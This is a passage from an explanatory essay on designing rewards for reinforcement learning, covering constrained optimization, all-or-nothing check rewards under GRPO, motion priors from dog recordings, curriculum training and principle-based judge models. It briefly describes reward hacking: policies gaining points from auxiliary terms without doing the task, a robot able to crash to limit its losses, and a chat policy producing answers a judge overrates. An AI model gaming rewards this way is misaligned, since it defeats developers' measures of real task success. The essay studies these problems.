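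An earlier paper, *Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Self-Learning in Conversational AI Systems* (2022), reports how much reward a conversational system lost in offline tests when it was constrained to stay within limits. In one test, a simple quadratic method reduced violations by 63.67 per cent, while reward fell only from 89.45 to 88.95 per cent. In a test that needed finer control over several limits, the method reduced violations by 65 per cent by one average and 28 per cent by another. If these are the usual micro and macro averages, the first counts all violations together and the second gives each limit equal weight, so violations of some limits fell by much less than 65 per cent.

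Developers can also turn every term into a check that an answer must pass. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) scores each response 0 or 1 for format, length and novelty, and uses the lowest of the three as the reward:

r = min(r_format, r_length, r_diversity)

A response gets a reward of 1 only if it passes all three checks, so the model cannot make up for a bad format with extra novelty. The developers have no weights to set, but they have to decide what counts as a pass.

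This reward also gives the model less information. A response that narrowly fails one check gets the same 0 as one that fails all three. Suppose a model passes each check half the time, independently. In a group of eight responses, the chance that none passes all three is about 34 per cent. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from such a group. A fourth check of the same difficulty would raise that chance to about 60 per cent. Each extra check therefore slows learning, unless the model already passes it nearly every time.

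### Learning to move from a dog

Robots trained only to complete a task often move in unnatural ways, so designers usually add reward terms that encourage physically plausible movement. Escontrela, Peng and colleagues replace those terms with a single "style reward" learned from recorded movement (*Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, 2022). For a four-legged robot, they used a few seconds of motion capture from a German Shepherd.

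In this approach, a second network learns to tell the dog's movements from the robot's, and the robot receives more style reward when the network scores its movements as more like the dog's. Training adds this style reward to a task reward, such as one for moving at a commanded speed. The researchers report that, without a complex reward function, the trained behaviour worked on a real robot, used energy efficiently and changed gait naturally.

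The designer no longer needs to decide what makes a gait look natural and write a penalty for each departure. But someone has to record or find suitable movements, fit them to the robot's body and decide how much style should count relative to the task. The recording also limits which movements the style reward can encourage. If the recorded dog only walks and trots on flat ground, the style reward may penalise the unusual steps that stairs require. To correct that, the designer would have to change the recordings, much as the chat assistant's company might collect new comparisons for a reward model.

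### Introducing terms after the task

Some rewards cause trouble only because a beginner receives every term at once. Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, from Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg, divide the reward into a base part for completing the task and an auxiliary part for how the robot should behave:

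r = r_base + w · r_aux

The policy first trains on r_base alone. Once a measure of its progress has stayed past a threshold for 20,000 steps, the program switches to the full reward. The program stores both rewards for every step, so it can reuse earlier experience after the switch.

Freitag and colleagues tested this on 15 simulated control tasks, with a penalty for large actions as the auxiliary part. They used two standard algorithms, SAC and TD3, and two penalty weights, which gives 60 comparisons with training on the full reward from the start. The curriculum had the higher average in 36 and the lower in 23, with one tie. In most cases, the ranges of results overlapped. They did not overlap in two tasks, one in which a simulated finger spins an object and one in which a two-legged figure runs:

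| Task and algorithm | Full reward from the start, w = 0.5 | Curriculum, w = 0.5 | Full reward from the start, w = 1 | Curriculum, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger, SAC | −118 | 545 | −118 | 630 |
| Finger, TD3 | −80 | 501 | −80 | 561 |
| Runner, SAC | −15 | 165 | −103 | 196 |
| Runner, TD3 | −3 | 84 | −61 | 202 |

All these scores use a penalty weight of 0.5, whatever the weight in training. The averages suggest that the curriculum helps a lot when the added terms stop a policy from learning the task, and otherwise makes little consistent difference. This is narrower than the claim by Freitag and colleagues that the curriculum is equal or better in almost all cases.

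They also say that the curriculum prevents reward hacking, by which they mean a policy collecting points from the auxiliary terms without doing the task. In the finger task, the full reward already ranked the two policies correctly, giving 545 to the one that spun the object and −118 to the one that did not. The policy trained without a curriculum had got stuck before finding the better behaviour. If the highest-scoring policy under a reward is bad, a curriculum that ends with that reward will still lead towards it.

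Freitag and colleagues also trained a simulated mobile robot to reach a goal while moving smoothly, at a set speed and close to a planned path. The curriculum raised its success rate, especially when the auxiliary terms had large weights. Introducing those terms gradually instead of all at once made little difference.

The designers still had to choose the reward's terms and their ranges. They left out a collision penalty because tests showed that it mainly hindered exploration without improving the final policy. They scaled the terms for smoothness, speed and path from −1 to 1 instead of from −1 to 0, because a robot that could only lose points could limit its losses by crashing at once.

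A curriculum therefore doesn't shorten the final reward, and it adds choices about which terms belong in the base part and when to switch. Freitag and colleagues used thresholds of −50 for the control tasks and −10 or −20 for the mobile robot, depending on the algorithm. They also describe mixed results from earlier curricula: one project taught legged robots to walk before gradually increasing the weight of penalty terms, and another, on autonomous trucks, added terms in three stages and found this largely ineffective.

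### Explaining the purpose of a rule

A company that scores answers with a judge model can give the judge a reason instead of a list of rules. The chat assistant's judge might have one rule against long answers, another in favour of medical warnings, and an exception for questions that ask for a list. The company could instead tell the judge that readers should get what they need to act safely, without having to read much else. The judge could apply this to the two painkillers and to a question that no rule covers, such as one about mixing cleaning products. This relies on knowledge the judge model already has, as in Barnett's argument about GPT-4.

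A principle is harder to check than a rule. Anyone can see whether an answer mentions liver disease, but two careful people may disagree about whether it includes more than the reader needs. If the policy learns to write answers that the judge overrates, developers may struggle to show that the judge is wrong or to work out which words in the principle to change.

A weak judge would make this worse. Mahmoud and colleagues' weaker judge often made mistakes even with specific criteria, and a broad principle would probably be harder for it to apply.

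The company could test its judge on answers its staff agree on, giving the judge only the principle and comparing its verdicts with theirs. When users report a new fault, the staff could add an example of it to the test set instead of adding a rule to the reward. The reward would stay short, but the test set would keep growing, and the staff would have to rerun it whenever they changed the principle or the judge.
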